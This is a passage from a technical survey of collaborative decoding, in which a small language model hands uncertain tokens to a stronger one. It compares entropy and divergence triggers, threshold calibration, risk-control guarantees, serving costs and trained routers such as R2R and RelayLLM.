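High entropy may mark points where the small model could continue from any of several tokens, including the one the strong model picks. Where the small model is confident but the strong model prefers a different token, that token may be one the small model would almost never write and can't build on. This would fit both sets of results. Akgül and colleagues found that a trained model's preferred token ranked about second on average among the base model's own predictions, so a base model can usually continue from it. A 0.6-billion-parameter model may often be unable to continue from the tokens of a reasoning model 13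 times its size. If this explanation is right, entropy's lead should shrink as the small model gets closer to the strong one.

The gate is another possible explanation. Huang and colleagues used a plain threshold, but Shen and colleagues also required each score to exceed a multiple of the average over the previous 64 tokens. If that average were normally 0.15 nats and the multiple were 3, a score would have to exceed 0.45 nats. A confident error with a divergence of 10 nats would add 0.16 nats to the average and double the required score for the next 64 tokens. An entropy peak of 2 nats would raise the required score by only a fifth. The gate may therefore have blocked useful takeovers after large divergences while barely affecting the entropy trigger. This would also explain why cross-entropy did worse than both of its parts.

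The triggers may also have caused takeovers on different problems. The paper shows that the rate varied little between problems for cross-entropy and KL, but it gives no such figures for entropy, which could have triggered more takeovers on the hard problems. It also doesn't report answer lengths. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, takeovers nearly doubled the average answer length, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens. If entropy led to longer answers than KL did, the same 8 percent would have meant more takeovers.

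To separate these explanations, researchers could run the entropy and KL triggers on Shen and colleagues' models with the same forced opening, first with their gate and then with a plain threshold. If entropy's lead disappeared with the plain threshold, the gate was responsible. A further run could give both triggers the same number of effective changes on each problem, to test whether the lead came from the amount of help or from where it was given. If entropy still led, they could allow takeovers only where the small model is confident and the strong model disagrees, and sort them by the probability the small model gave the strong model's token. The open-choice explanation predicts that takeovers help least where that probability was lowest.

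## Setting the threshold, and how much the results depend on it

The threshold determines how many tokens the strong model writes, and it can matter as much as the choice of signal. When Shen and colleagues raised their target from 3 to 5 percent of tokens, accuracy rose by 23 points with cross-entropy, 10 with KL(small‖strong) and 5.5 with entropy. For comparison, the difference in accuracy between entropy and KL(small‖strong) at equal rates was 10 points.

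### The calibration recipe

Shen and colleagues set their thresholds before the loop runs and apply them in the last of four steps:

1. The small model answers 500 problems from the GSM8K training set alone, and the software computes the score at every token.
2. For a target share r, the threshold τ is the value that a share r of those scores exceed.
3. A multiplier λ compares high scores with the average score.
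4. In the live loop, the strong model takes over when a token's score exceeds both τ and λ times the average of the previous 64 scores.

They use the same τ and λ on every benchmark.

With cross-entropy and a 3 percent target, τ is 0.467 nats and λ is 3.114. Suppose a token scores 0.60 nats. If the last 64 scores average 0.10, the second condition requires 0.31 nats, so the strong model takes over. If they average 0.25, it requires 0.78 nats, so the small model keeps writing. Near the start of an answer, the average covers fewer tokens. At the second token, it is the first token's score, so a first score of 1 nat would raise the requirement to 3.1 nats.

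Anyone reproducing the recipe will find two versions of λ in the paper. The formula divides the average of the scores above τ by the average of all scores. But in the table of thresholds, τ/λ is the same at every target for a given benchmark (0.150 for GSM8K), which fits a much smaller λ, equal to τ divided by the average score. In the GSM8K text, 1 percent of scores exceed 3.667 nats and another 2 percent lie between 0.467 and 3.667, so the scores above a τ of 0.467 average at least 1.53 nats. With an average score of 0.150, the formula would make λ at least 10. After a stretch of average text, a score would then have to exceed 1.5 nats instead of 0.47.

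### Target and actual rates

The strong model wrote more tokens than the target in every case. The table pairs the lower target with the lower reported rate.

| Score | Small model | Target 3% | Target 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Qwen3-0.6B | 4% | 13% |
| KL(small‖strong) | Qwen3-0.6B | 8% | 17% |
| Entropy | Qwen3-0.6B | 8% | 20% |
| Cross-entropy | Qwen3-1.7B | 6% | 16% |

The excess must come from the live text, where a larger share of scores is above τ than in the calibration text. On the calibration text that share is exactly r, and the second condition can only remove takeovers. Unlike the calibration text, the live text contains tokens from the strong model, and most of its problems are harder than those in GSM8K.

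Shen and colleagues also fitted cross-entropy thresholds on each benchmark separately, again using text that the small model wrote alone, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of the problems. The last column shows an estimate of how many tokens would exceed the threshold fitted on GSM8K for a 3 percent target. The estimates come from interpolating between the listed thresholds on a logarithmic scale, and for AMC from extrapolating slightly beyond them.

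| Benchmark | Average score | τ for 1% | τ for 3% | τ for 5% | Tokens above 0.467 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.150 | 3.667 | 0.467 | 0.239 | 3.0% |
| MATH-500 | 0.156 | 3.649 | 1.095 | 0.372 | 4.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 0.146 | 3.509 | 0.997 | 0.293 | 4.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 0.185 | 3.630 | 1.164 | 0.539 | 5.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.114 | 3.181 | 0.772 | 0.187 | 3.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.176 | 4.121 | 1.306 | 0.417 | 4.8% |

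The last column averages 4.3 percent, so harder problems could explain the whole excess at the lower target. At the higher target, the same estimate gives about 6 percent, but the strong model wrote 13 percent.

The takeovers probably cause much of the rest. Text in a reasoning model's style is unfamiliar to a base model, so when the base model has to continue it, the two models disagree more often and the trigger fires again. If each takeover directly leads to m more on average, an initial takeover rate of b grows to b/(1 − m). With m = 0.54, a rate of 6 percent would become 13 percent.

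The gate may explain why this happened mainly at the higher target. Raising the target from 3 to 5 percent roughly halves both τ, from 0.467 to 0.239, and λ, from 3.114 to 1.591. If a run of takeovers pushes the recent average up to 0.5 nats, the next takeover needs a score of 1.56 nats at the lower target but only 0.80 at the higher one. The second condition therefore does much less to keep one takeover from triggering another.

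Target and actual takeover rates nearly agreed in one experiment where takeovers hardly changed the style of the text. In *Precision on Demand*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) ran Qwen3-0.6B with 4-bit weights and recomputed uncertain tokens with 8-bit weights. They used 32 GSM8K training problems to choose entropy thresholds of 1.55, 1.16, 0.76 and 0.31 nats for target rates of 3, 7, 15 and 30 percent. On text that the 8-bit version wrote for new GSM8K problems, the actual rates were 2.6, 6.9, 14.9 and 30.1 percent. In the live loop, the threshold for 15 percent gave a rate of about 16 percent. The two versions preferred the same token at 96 percent of positions, which fits the explanation above. But the calibration and test problems also came from the same benchmark, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of similar text style from that of similar problems.

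A direct remedy is to calibrate on live text by running the loop with an initial threshold, collecting scores from the mixed text, refitting the threshold, and repeating until the actual rate matches the target.

### Whether thresholds carry over between datasets

In the main experiments by Shen and colleagues, the thresholds vary nearly threefold across datasets, from 0.467 to 1.306 at a 3 percent target and from 0.187 to 0.539 at 5 percent. The paper calls the thresholds stable across datasets, but its example is a 1 percent target, where the highest is only 1.3 times the lowest.

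The threefold range in thresholds has only a modest effect on text that the small model writes alone, because few scores fall inside that range. The GSM8K threshold would select between 3 and about 5 percent of tokens on every benchmark. The live loop is more sensitive, since halving both τ and λ tripled the actual rate with cross-entropy. The paper also states that refitted thresholds preserve the recovery curve, but the appendix it cites lists thresholds without accuracies.

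The thresholds in *Sparse but Critical* varied much more. On AIME 2024, forward swaps used a Jensen-Shannon threshold of 0.002 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.08 for Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a fortyfold difference. The results show that sparse takeovers can work at a well-chosen threshold, but not that one threshold would work everywhere.

### How the budget changes the comparison between signals

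Khan and colleagues also tested the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, as a signal. They identified the first token at which the 4-bit version, generating text on its own, differed from the 8-bit version's answer, and checked whether each trigger would have fired there.

| Share of tokens selected (entropy, margin) | First departures caught by entropy | First departures caught by margin |
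|---|---|---|
| 2.6%, 2.6% | 7% | 18% |
| 6.9%, 6.1% | 26% | 42% |
| 14.9%, 14.7% | 58% | 85% |
| 30.1%, 29.3% | 99% | 99% |

The margin caught more than twice as many departures as entropy at the tightest threshold, but the same number at the loosest, 30 percent. Testing only at 30 percent would have made the choice of metric seem not to matter.

The margin has an advantage here because a small change in the weights can most easily swap the top two tokens when their logits are close. Entropy did slightly better on another measure. At the 15 percent target, the tokens it selected accounted for 59 percent of the total KL between the two versions, compared with 55 percent for the margin. Neither measure shows how many answers would improve. In live runs on 150 problems, the entropy trigger at 16 percent scored 62.7 percent, compared with 55.3 percent for the 4-bit version and 64.0 percent for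 the 8-bit version. The sample was too small to distinguish the trigger's performance from that of either version.

### A bound on the whole text

A threshold on KL(small‖strong) limits how far the finished text can stray from what the strong model would have written. *Sparse but Critical* proves this as follows. Let P be the distribution over whole texts that the loop produces, and Q the distribution when the strong model writes alone. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so log(P/Q) is a sum with one term for each token. Averaging that sum over texts from the loop gives

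KL(P‖Q) = Σ E[KL between the loop's and the strong model's next-token distributions]

with one term for each position. At a takeover the two distributions are identical, so the term is 0. At every other token the small model writes, and KL(small‖strong) is at most the threshold ε, because otherwise the trigger would have fired. If N is the number of tokens that the small model writes, then

KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε × E[N]

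With a threshold of 0.1 nats per token and 1,000 untouched tokens, the bound on the KL for the whole text is 100 nats, which guarantees almost nothing. To guarantee an accuracy within 10 percentage points of the strong model's, the total variation between P and Q must be at most 0.1. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.02 nats for the whole text would be enough. Over 1,000 tokens, that requires a threshold of 0.00002 nats per token.

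Replacing the threshold ε with the average KL at the untouched tokens turns the bound into an equality. That average is usually far below ε, but even 0.005 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 1,000 tokens.

The bound also doesn't cover most of the triggers in use. The swap experiments used Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the paper proves a similar result only for a modified version whose weights depend on the text so far. An entropy threshold gives no bound because it misses confident errors.

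### What shifts a threshold later

A higher sampling temperature can raise entropy even if the software always computes it from the distribution at temperature 1, because the model picks unlikely tokens more often and then has to continue from unusual text. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the average token entropy of Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 rose with temperature. On easy and medium questions, right answers had higher entropy than wrong ones at low temperatures and lower entropy at high temperatures. An entropy threshold chosen at a high temperature, where it flags wrong answers more often than right ones, may therefore do the reverse at a low temperature.

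Retraining the small model can raise or lower its entropy. In *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the small model in Shen and colleagues' main experiments, to imitate each of three larger Qwen3 models. With every teacher, minimising KL(strong‖small) raised the small model's entropy on MATH-500 and minimising KL(small‖strong) lowered it. The choice of divergence had two to three times as much effect as whether the small model or the teacher generated the training text.

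For KL(strong‖small), there is an exact relation at the end of training. Multiplying all the small model's logits by a common factor slightly above or below 1 can no longer reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that factor is 0. Working this out gives

average entropy of small = average entropy of strong + average remaining KL(strong‖small)

If the strong model's entropy averages 0.30 nats on the training text and the remaining KL is 0.10, the small model's entropy averages 0.40. With a fixed entropy threshold, the trigger may fire more or less often after retraining, depending on the training objective, even if the small model makes the same number of errors. These figures are averages, so the change in the share of tokens above a particular threshold has to be measured.

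The same threshold can be exceeded more or less often when the subject changes, even if the models don't. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a threshold on a model's internal activations so that 10 percent of positions in general text exceeded it. On answers full of numbers, 3.8 percent of positions did, and on chat instructions, 12.7 percent. These measurements used fixed text, so no intervention had altered what came next. Context length may matter too. *SinkRouter* (2026), a method that skips part of a model's attention computation, found that one threshold gave similar rates across tasks but different rates at different context lengths. Felicio found that the conversion from KL to disagreement depends on the calibration text, so a threshold on average KL does too.

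### Ways to choose a threshold

A fixed threshold is the simplest choice and the easiest to get wrong. *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding* (2025) derives an entropy threshold from validation data but then rounds it to 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0. In Khan and colleagues' model, lowering the threshold from 1.55 to 1.16 nats raised the takeover rate from 2.6 to 6.9 percent, so rounding on that scale could change the number of takeovers severalfold. *AdaDec* (2025), a code generation method in which the model looks further ahead at uncertain tokens, learns the entropy threshold for each model. Compared with using 1.2 for all models, this improved Pass@1, the share of problems solved on the first attempt, by 1.76 percent on average. Both versions used the same signal, so the improvement came entirely from tuning the threshold.

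Setting the threshold as a quantile lets it adapt to the model and the text. *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses a percentile within each answer because entropy levels differ between models, datasets and problems. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), a shared threshold that marked the top 20 percent of tokens in a training batch could mark only 4.34 percent in low-entropy answers. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that a per-answer quantile keeps selecting tokens as training makes a model more confident, whereas a fixed threshold may stop selecting them.

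All three methods select tokens in finished answers, whereas a live trigger has to select them while the answer is being generated. A per-answer quantile also produces the same share of takeovers whether or not the small model can solve the problem alone, although a low rate may be right for low-entropy answers. When most scores are tied at zero, as in Mudgal's entropy logs for very small models, a quantile can't separate them.

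A running budget limits how often the strong model can take over as the text grows. *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues, 2026) lets the strong model write short segments when a predictor of failure exceeds a threshold. The system waits before the first handover, pauses after each one and caps the number per answer, because text just after a handover can immediately trigger another. With these limits, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored between 88.0 and 92.2 percent on 200 GSM8K problems across three threshold settings, using 91 to 152 strong-model tokens per answer. However, early false alarms can use up the capped number of handovers before a later error.

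Another option is to adjust the threshold after every token:

τ(next) = τ + η(g − r)

Here g is 1 at a takeover and 0 elsewhere, r is the target takeover rate and η is a small step size. A takeover raises the threshold τ, and every other token lowers it slightly. Adding up these changes over T tokens gives an actual takeover rate of r + (final τ − initial τ)/(ηT). With a 4 percent target, a step size of 0.1 and 2,000 tokens, the actual rate is 5 percent if the threshold rises by 2 nats. Carrying the threshold over from one problem to the next would let hard problems use more of the budget than easy ones.

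Conformal risk control aims to limit errors rather than takeovers. It needs a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. It also needs calibration problems that are exchangeable with the new ones, which means that shuffling them all together would make no statistical difference. If the losses on n problems add up to k, a threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

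The expected loss on a new problem is then at most α. With 500 problems and a limit of 10 percent, the method allows up to 49 errors. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses this method to decide when one model should defer to another, and *RACER* (2026) gives a related guarantee for sending questions to one of several models.

Single-token takeovers don't fit these conditions well. More takeovers sometimes lower accuracy, so the loss can rise as the trigger becomes more cautious. Tokens within an answer depend on one another, and *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) points out that even the steps of one task may not be exchangeable. Scores from one run also can't show what would have happened at another threshold, because the text would have been different.

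One solution is to treat each problem as a single example and run the complete loop on it at every candidate threshold. The Learn-Then-Test method then tests whether each threshold keeps the error below α, and controls the chance of accepting one that doesn't. It works even if the loss doesn't steadily rise or fall as the threshold changes. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this method to decide when a model can stop reasoning early. Testing ten thresholds on 500 problems would take 5,000 complete runs, and the guarantee would hold only for problems of the same kind.

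A guarantee may also cover only some of a system's answers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) limits errors among the answers that a system keeps from its cheaper model. In one test with a 20 percent limit, 8.03 percent of those answers were wrong. The remaining 32.77 percent of questions went to a stronger model, and the system's overall error rate was 16.10 percent. The stronger model must therefore have got about a third of its questions wrong, and the guarantee didn't cover those errors. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) addresses how to turn separate checks on each stage into a guarantee for the whole system.

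Even a random trigger could meet a guarantee if it handed enough tokens to the stronger model, so the useful comparison is how many takeovers each signal needs to meet it.

### Telling a metric effect from a tuning effect

1. Compare signals at the same actual rate. Between Shen and colleagues' two cross-entropy runs, accuracy rose by about 2.6 points for each extra percentage point of takeovers, so a small mismatch in rates can look like a better metric.
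2. Fit every threshold on the same held-out problems and try equally many values for each signal. Trivedi and colleagues report the best accuracy over several thresholds for each segment length, which makes some of the differences between lengths hard to interpret.
3. Use the same gate for every signal, then repeat the test with a plain threshold.
4. Test at least one tight and one loose budget, since a real difference between signals can disappear when the trigger fires often.
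5. Move each threshold up and down by about 20 percent. If accuracy changes by as much as the gap between the signals, the comparison needs a full curve for each one.
6. Before concluding that a signal doesn't work, try the whole range of thresholds. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) did this for a system that rolled an agent back when it seemed likely to fail. Six thresholds gave success rates between 43 and 54 percent, all below the 57 percent without intervention, so a badly chosen threshold was not the main problem.
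7. Measure the actual rate again after changing the temperature, either model or the subject. If it has moved, recalibrate before attributing a change in accuracy to the signal.

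## Costs of running a trigger, and trained alternatives

The intervention rate is a poor guide to how much compute and time a system uses. The small model runs at almost every token, a divergence trigger also needs the strong model at every position, and each takeover adds delay. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, entropy clearly beat divergence when 8 percent of tokens were handed over. A system with that intervention rate still takes about 30 percent as long as the strong model would alone.

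### Counting forward passes

A forward pass is one run of a model over some text. A model needs one pass per token to write text, but a single pass over existing text gives its next-token distribution at every position. Reading takes as much arithmetic as writing the same text, but it is much faster. According to *Speculative Decoding with Big Little Decoder*, this is because most of the time in a writing step is spent loading the model's weights from memory, and when the model reads, one load can serve many tokens.

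*TokenRouter* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports measured times of 6.0 milliseconds per step for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 27.9 milliseconds for one with 32 billion. The table combines these times with an 8 percent takeover rate and leaves out handover delays.

| Trigger | Small-model passes per token | Strong-model passes per token | Milliseconds per token | Share of strong model's time |
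|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (strong model alone) | 0 | 1 | 27.9 | 100% |
| Random | 0.92 | 0.08 | 7.8 | 28% |
| Entropy | 1 | 0.08 | 8.2 | 30% |
| Divergence, checked at every token | 1 | 1 | 33.9 | 122% |
| Divergence, checked in blocks of eight | 1.31 | 0.16 | 12.5 | 45% |
| Entropy, then a divergence check | 1.06 | 0.09 | 8.9 | 32% |

For entropy, the sum is 6.0 + 0.08 × 27.9 = 8.2. Calculating the entropy adds almost nothing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured 0.028 milliseconds per token in *R-Stitch*. A random trigger takes slightly less time because it can choose the strong model before the small one has run.

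Checking divergence at every token is slower than using the strong model alone, whatever the threshold. Running the two models in parallel on separate hardware would only match the strong model's 27.9 milliseconds per token. Checking in blocks avoids this delay. The small model drafts eight tokens, the strong model checks them in one pass, and the system discards the rest of the draft after the first takeover. If each token has an independent 8 percent chance of a takeover, a block yields (1 − 0.92⁸)/0.08 = 6.1 tokens on average and takes 8 × 6.0 + 27.9 = 75.9 milliseconds.

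The simple sum is close to the measured time when the system handles one request at a time. In Fu and colleagues' R2R experiments, the small model alone took 7.1 milliseconds per token and the strong model alone took 32.8. When they ran together, the strong model wrote 12.4 percent of tokens. The sum gives 11.1 milliseconds per token, and the measured time was 11.9.

None of these triggers greatly reduces the strong model's arithmetic. Before each takeover, the strong model must read everything the small model has written since the last one, so by the end it has processed nearly the whole text. R2R's main efficiency measure, the average number of parameters used per token, leaves out this reading. R2R averaged 5.5 billion parameters per token instead of 32 billion, a 5.8-fold reduction, but it wrote only 2.8 times as many tokens per second. Its answers were also longer, so it finished them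 only 2.3 times as fast.

The strong model's server also has to keep its cache of the text between takeovers. Otherwise, it would have to process the text again at each takeover, for a total of about 160,000 tokens over the 160 takeovers in a 2,000-token answer.

### Serving many requests at once

Servers usually process requests in batches, so each loading of the weights serves the whole batch. This makes the strong model much faster and leaves less time to save. On MATH problems, Chen and colleagues' entropy-triggered system took 16.6 seconds per answer when handling one request at a time, compared with 38.3 for the strong model alone. With batches of eight, the system took 15.0 seconds and the strong model 16.1. With batches of 16, the system was slower, at 12.0 seconds compared with 11.1.

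Takeovers also break up batches. A request that arrives while the strong model is running a step has to wait for the next step. Standard serving software makes this worse by treating every returning request as new. When *TokenRouter* timed such a setup, the small model's computation took 1.6 of the 37 milliseconds in each step, and most of the rest was spent finding and updating stored text.

TokenRouter keeps each request's state while the other model works on it, runs the two models on separate schedules, and holds requests for the strong model until there are enough for a batch. With eight requests at once, separate schedules raised R2R's speed from 231 to 297 tokens per second, and waiting for fuller batches raised it to 372.

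The tests covered five methods, and the table shows four of them with the model pairs from their original papers. R2R and CITER use trained routers, Co-LLM trains the small model to estimate when it should defer, and R-Stitch uses entropy. Speeds are in tokens per second, summed over all requests.

| Method | Requests at once | Strong model alone | Original code | TokenRouter | Seconds per answer, strong alone | Seconds per answer, TokenRouter |
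|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | 1 | 40.2 | 54.8 | 105.8 | 388 | 144 |
| | 4 | 145.3 | 89.6 | 244.6 | 412 | 270 |
| CITER | 1 | 34.4 | 14.3 | 50.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| | 4 | 123.7 | 17.2 | 149.3 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Co-LLM | 1 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 28.6 | 12.7 | 7.6 |
| | 4 | 134.8 | 3.5 | 76.0 | 13.4 | 11.5 |
| R-Stitch | 1 | 40.8 | not released | 55.8 | 342 | 119 |
| | 4 | 150.4 | not released | 140.6 | 361 | 151 |

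With four requests at once, R2R's original code was slower than the strong model alone. TokenRouter made R2R faster than the strong model again, but the speedup fell from 2.6 times with one request to 1.7 times with four.

Co-LLM and R-Stitch generated fewer tokens per second than the strong model when serving four requests but finished each answer sooner, so their answers must have been shorter, by about 60 percent for R-Stitch. Finishing sooner is an improvement only if the shorter answers are still correct.

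The fifth method, ME, chooses among three models after every token according to fixed weights, so it is close to a random trigger. It ran only with Qwen3 models. Across all five methods on a common set of tasks, TokenRouter was between 2 and 64 times as fast as the best existing implementation, so the serving software can affect speed more than the choice of signal. None of the five is a divergence trigger, and the overhead of one under these conditions has not been measured.

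### How much to hand over

If the strong model generates more than one token per handover, the delay of each handover is spread over more text, but the strong model also generates tokens that the small model could have generated adequately.

When the small model's entropy exceeds a threshold, R-Stitch discards that model's token and the strong model writes until its own entropy falls to the threshold. Chen and colleagues divide entropy by its maximum, so their main threshold of 0.02 is about 0.24 nats for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The table shows results at that threshold on 30 AIME problems, with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens. The figure before each arrow is for the strong model alone, and the figure after it is for R-Stitch.

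| Strong model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Written by strong model | Milliseconds per token | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.3 → 40.0 | 6,700 → 4,531 | 58% | 12.9 → 13.7 | 87 → 62 |
| 14B | 43.3 → 43.3 | 6,243 → 4,080 | 42% | 24.5 → 21.5 | 153 → 88 |
| 32B | 43.3 → 50.0 | 7,334 → 5,571 | 45% | 48.4 → 33.2 | 355 → 185 |

In R-Stitch, the strong model wrote around half of the text, far more than in R2R. With the 7-billion-parameter model, R-Stitch was slower per token than the strong model alone, and all of its speedup came from shorter answers. The small model in these tests had been trained to reason briefly. The shorter answers may also explain the higher accuracy, because fewer of them reached the length limit.

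R-Stitch gave a better balance of accuracy and time than choosing the model at random for each token. Part of that advantage probably comes from switching models less often, since entropy selects runs of tokens while random choice switches constantly. A random control with spans of the same length would separate this effect from any benefit of using entropy to choose the tokens.

A system can also hand over whole reasoning steps to the stronger model. Chen and colleagues tested one in which a separate reward model scores the small model's steps. With the 7-billion-parameter strong model, the system scored 81.6 percent on MATH and took 25 seconds per answer, compared with 87.0 percent and 17 seconds for R-Stitch. However, the reward model had been trained for particular models and may have scored this pair's steps inaccurately.

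*RelayLLM* provides a cleaner comparison of lengths because it retrained the same small model to request 20, 100 or 500 tokens at a time. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 49.4, 49.6 and 51.2 percent, while the strong model wrote 1.3, 2.9 and 5.4 percent of the text. A version that chose its own lengths scored 49.5 percent, with the strong model writing 1.1 percent of the text, only slightly less than when the small model always requested 20 tokens.

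Routing each whole question to one model is the easiest option to serve because the models never alternate within an answer. But in the R2R experiments, four methods that did this averaged 29 to 31 percent accuracy while using about 14 billion parameters per token, whereas R2R averaged 46 percent with 5.6 billion.

### A cheap test followed by a check

The two-stage design comes from *Big Little Decoder* (2023). The first stage fires when the small model's highest token probability is too low. The strong model must then process the new text before it can take over, and the same pass gives its distribution at every earlier position. The second stage uses these distributions to find the first token to which the strong model assigns too low a probability. The strong model replaces that token, and the system discards everything after it.

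This can catch confident errors that the first stage misses. Suppose the small model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.98, as in row (d) of the five-row table. Its confidence is too high and its entropy too low to trigger a takeover, so it writes that token and ten more. Its confidence then drops, and the strong model reads the new text. The strong model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.02, so the token's surprise is −log 0.02 = 3.9 nats. With a threshold of 3 nats, the system goes back and corrects the error. The synonym in row (e) has a surprise of only 2.5 nats, so the system keeps it.

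The check needs an extra pass only when it finds a token to undo. The last row of the cost table assumes that it undoes one token in every 100 and discards six tokens each time, which raises the time per token from 8.2 to 8.9 milliseconds. But the second stage runs only after the first has fired, so if the small model makes a confident error and stays confident to the end, nothing checks the error unless the system forces a final pass. A harmless difference to which the strong model assigns a low probability also wastes more work here than in the one-token loop, because the system discards all the text after it.

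On translation and summarisation, *Big Little Decoder* was up to 1.85 times as fast as the large model with no loss of quality, and up to 2.12 times as fast with a loss of about one point.

Its successors mostly check drafts in blocks. Fuzzy speculative decoding, described earlier, drops the confidence test and relies on divergence alone. The speculative cascades of Narasimhan and colleagues include a variant of *Big Little Decoder* as a special case, along with a rule designed to give the best balance of quality and speed. Under that rule, the strong model takes over when

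highest small-model probability < highest strong-model probability − α × TV

Here α sets the penalty for a handover, and TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. A handover slows generation only when it causes a drafted token to be rejected, which happens with probability TV. The rule therefore requires a larger gain in confidence when a rejection is more likely. With Gemma and T5 models, speculative cascades balanced speed and quality better than ordinary cascades or speculative decoding.

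However, this rule misses the error in row (d), as does the simpler confidence comparison described earlier. The older surprise check is the better second stage for catching confident errors.

### What a trained router adds

R2R replaces the entropy threshold with a small neural network trained on the sentence-level labels described earlier. The router has 56 million parameters and three inputs, all available from the small model's own pass:

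- the 100 highest logits, which show how uncertain the small model is
- the embedding of the token it picked, meaning the vector that represents that token, because rare tokens were more often divergent
- the activations of its last layer, which carry information about the context

The router outputs a probability that the token is divergent. If this probability exceeds a threshold chosen on validation problems, the strong model writes that one token. The table shows accuracy in percent for models of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

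| Benchmark | Small alone | Strong alone | R2R | Tokens written by strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 12 | 57 | 55 | 12% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9 | 45 | 39 | 11% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8 | 46 | 44 | 15% |

R2R recovered most of the gap on all three benchmarks, but the small model's scores are oddly low. Guessing on GPQA-Diamond would give 25 percent, and the small model's AIME answers averaged 28,200 tokens with a limit of about 32,000. Many answers probably never finished, perhaps because greedy decoding led to endless repetition. Almost any takeover might have broken such a loop, so a random trigger would have been an especially useful control.

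Fu and colleagues also retrained the router with fewer inputs. Accuracy on AIME fell from 55 to 47 percent without the logits, and to 42 percent without the token embedding as well. The strong model's share rose slightly each time. The drops amount to about five and three of the 60 problems. They suggest that the logits help a router that already sees the activations. The ablation does not include a plain entropy threshold at the same intervention rate, so it does not show how much the router improves on entropy alone.

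R-Stitch comes closer to that test. Its extended version, R-Stitch+, trains a router by reinforcement learning and consults it only where entropy exceeds a very low threshold. The reward is higher for right answers and falls with the estimated time they take. The table compares R-Stitch+ with two fixed entropy thresholds, using the 7-billion-parameter strong model. Each cell gives accuracy in percent and seconds per answer.

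| Benchmark | Entropy threshold 0.02 | Entropy threshold 0.03 | Trained router |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 40.0 / 62 | 30.0 / 42 | 40.0 / 37 |
| OlympiadBench | 51.9 / 70 | 48.6 / 51 | 52.0 / 45 |
| AMC | 69.9 / 35 | 69.9 / 25 | 68.7 / 21 |
| MATH | 87.0 / 17 | 85.6 / 15 | 86.6 / 16 |
| Minerva | 33.1 / 19 | 33.1 / 15 | 35.3 / 15 |

On AIME and OlympiadBench, the router was as accurate as the lower threshold and took about 60 percent as long. On the other three benchmarks, a well-chosen threshold did nearly as well as the router. Training therefore seems to help most on hard problems, where many uncertain tokens don't need the strong model.

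### A small model that asks for help

RelayLLM has no separate router, so the small model has to learn to use its command for help. Training begins with the small model's own answers, into which the researchers insert commands at random places so that it learns the format. Reinforcement learning then teaches it when to ask, using eight attempts at each problem:

- If any attempt succeeds without help, unaided right answers earn 1.5, and aided ones earn 1 minus the strong model's share of the text.
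- If only aided attempts succeed, attempts that didn't ask for help lose a point.
- If every attempt fails, those that asked still earn a small reward.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for a 1.7-billion-parameter small model and an 8-billion-parameter strong one.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens written by strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 42.5 | 0% |
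| Small model after reinforcement learning without help | 44.1 | 0% |
| CITER | 46.8 | 1.34% |
| RelayLLM, rewarded only for accuracy and low use | 49.3 | 0.43% |
| RelayLLM, full reward | 49.5 | 1.07% |
| RelayLLM, full reward, with requests blocked | 44.2 | 0% |
| Strong model alone | 54.1 | 100% |

Blocking the small model's requests for help removes about 5.3 of the 7 points gained, so most of the benefit depends on those requests. With the elaborate reward, the model gained only 0.2 points more than with the simple one and used 2.5 times as many strong-model tokens.

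The strong model's ability doesn't explain all of that benefit. When *RelayLLM* replaced the strong model with one of 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy was still higher than when requests were blocked. The trained model may have come to rely on being interrupted, or blocking the command may have disrupted its writing.

The paper's random control is weak. It sends whole questions to the strong model at random, which at a share of 1.07 percent raises expected accuracy by only 0.1 points. RelayLLM's reported 6.9-point lead over this control is therefore almost its entire gain over the untrained small model, including the gain from training. A control that places the trained model's requests at random, with the same lengths, would test whether RelayLLM places them at the right moments.

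RelayLLM's reported cost saving of 98.2 percent counts only the strong model's tokens. The strong model writes 1.07 percent of the tokens in RelayLLM, while a random router would have to send it about 60 percent of questions to match RelayLLM's accuracy. Averaged over the tokens both models write, RelayLLM uses 1.8 billion parameters per token and the random router 5.5 billion, a saving of 68 percent if the answers are equally long.

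### Training costs and new model pairs

R2R's labels took 448 GPU-hours to produce. On AIME, R2R saved 280 seconds per answer on two GPUs, or 0.16 GPU-hours, so it would save as much compute as the labelling used after about 2,900 answers. With four requests at once on TokenRouter, the saving per answer is about an eighth as large, so it would take around 23,000 answers. Neither estimate includes the compute used to train the router. RelayLLM needs no such labels, but the strong model has to respond to requests throughout reinforcement learning.

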